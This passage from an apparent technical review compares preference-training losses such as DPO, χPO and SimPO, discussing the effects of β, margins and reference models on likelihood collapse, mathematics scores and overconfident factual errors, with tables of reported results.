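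The proof for χPO assumes limits on the implicit rewards of all possible responses, including those missing from the data, but the loss uses only the recorded pairs. When both responses in a pair have lost most of their probability, z is close to zero and z + log z is nearly the same as log z, so the new term offers little direct protection against the fall in likelihood.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with three random seeds. The table gives average win rates.

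| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At their best settings the two methods are tied, so χPO's advantage is robustness to long training and a low β. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO regularizes more strongly because it adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 also depends on the setup, because Llama 3.1 8B did best at an even lower β in the wider search. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce χPO's results.

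Neither loss in this comparison has an added margin, so the results are relevant to margins only to the extent that adding a margin is similar to lowering β.

### SimPO without a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO's loss, without the margin and length averaging, follows from replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or variety in the model's output. The best model's probabilities are then proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is the strength of the bonus, and do not depend on π_ref. The bonus discourages the model from concentrating on a few responses, but it does not keep the model close to its starting point.

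They tested this objective in reinforcement learning, with Pythia models generating new summaries during training. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable with a KL penalty, but the models with an entropy bonus over-optimized at all three sizes. Lower learning rates stabilized the smallest and largest models but not the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Because these runs had no margin and used newly generated responses, they are better evidence of the risk of dropping the reference model than of the effect of SimPO's loss.

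In a smaller experiment in the same paper that does isolate the margin, Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion-parameter model with SimPO on fixed summary pairs and varied γ from 0 to 2. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, every SimPO run over-optimized, even with γ = 0. The likelihoods of the responses fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, with γ between 0 and 1, SimPO trained well. This suggests that a margin aggravates over-optimization that a high learning rate has already caused, but the evidence is thin because the experiment used one small model and a single run per setting.

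Like *RainbowPO*, Çağatan and Akgün treat γ as a partial substitute for the reference model. The reference model's log-probability gap stayed within a fairly narrow range in their DPO run, but they describe it as typically negative. A negative gap lowers the lead that DPO requires, while γ raises the lead that SimPO requires, so the two would have opposite effects on training.

### Losses in mathematics

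Preference training on general chat data can make a model worse at mathematics. In the SimPO paper's main evaluation, Llama-3-Instruct scored 68.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before preference training. It scored 50.7% after SimPO, 49.8% after DPO and 58.2% after IPO. DPO has no added margin and its score fell the most, so a margin isn't necessary for a drop of this size. IPO's smaller drop would fit the idea that its target limits how far the model moves. But IPO also improved the chat win rate least, so it may just have changed the model less.

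Meng and colleagues discuss falling likelihoods as one possible cause of the decline in mathematics performance, along with the training data, the hyperparameters and the format of the test prompts. A correct solution and a wrong one can differ by a single number, and entanglement affects such similar pairs most. The data clearly matter, because the Qwen models in the wider comparison improved at mathematics under all three losses when they trained on pairs of worked solutions.

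Adding a supervised loss on the winning responses to SimPO substantially improved its GSM8K score but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The entanglement example shows how such a loss can help. The winner's likelihood stops falling once the supervised term increases the upward push on the winner by a quarter, while the loser's likelihood continues to fall. With a margin of 1, the supervised term would have to be 65% stronger to have the same effect, because the margin strengthens the preference push. Meng and colleagues changed the supervised term but not γ, so their test doesn't measure how much of the damage the margin causes.

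### Confident wrong answers

Wider gaps may also make models overconfident in false answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors as their base versions. Instruction tuning includes much more than a preference loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate DPO's effect.

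In a more direct test, Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes over the data and compared this with a version that limits u to a ceiling. Once a pair's gap reaches the ceiling, the pair no longer affects the model. The ceiling is at most 3.8, and is lower for prompts where the reference model's predictions for the start of the answer are less certain.

| Passes | DPO, confident errors | DPO, accuracy | With ceiling, confident errors | With ceiling, accuracy |
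|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

A ceiling ends the push to widen a pair's gap, while a margin prolongs it, so this is good evidence that continued widening does harm. But the benefit is small in ordinary training, where the ceiling prevented only 39 errors, or 2.4%, after one pass. A pilot with 2,000 questions also included a constant ceiling. Plain DPO produced 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for the constant ceiling and 138 for the default variable one. The last two results are too close to show whether adjusting the ceiling for uncertainty helps.

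After ten passes, DPO had lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 61.8%. The GSM8K score stayed at 49.51%, so DPO did not repeat the large loss in mathematics reported in the SimPO paper. An identical score to two decimal places is surprising after so much training, so the experiment is worth repeating.

Huang, Li and colleagues also compared DPO with SimPO at γ = 1, using one pass over 3,000 pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,641 with DPO and to 1,687 with SimPO, while accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1% with DPO and to 45.4% with SimPO. They attribute SimPO's result to its missing reference model and constant margin, but they didn't run SimPO with γ = 0, so it's unclear how much each contributed. They also didn't vary a margin on its own, but they found that lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raised DPO's confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701. A margin weakens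 regularization in a similar way early in training, so it would probably increase such errors too.
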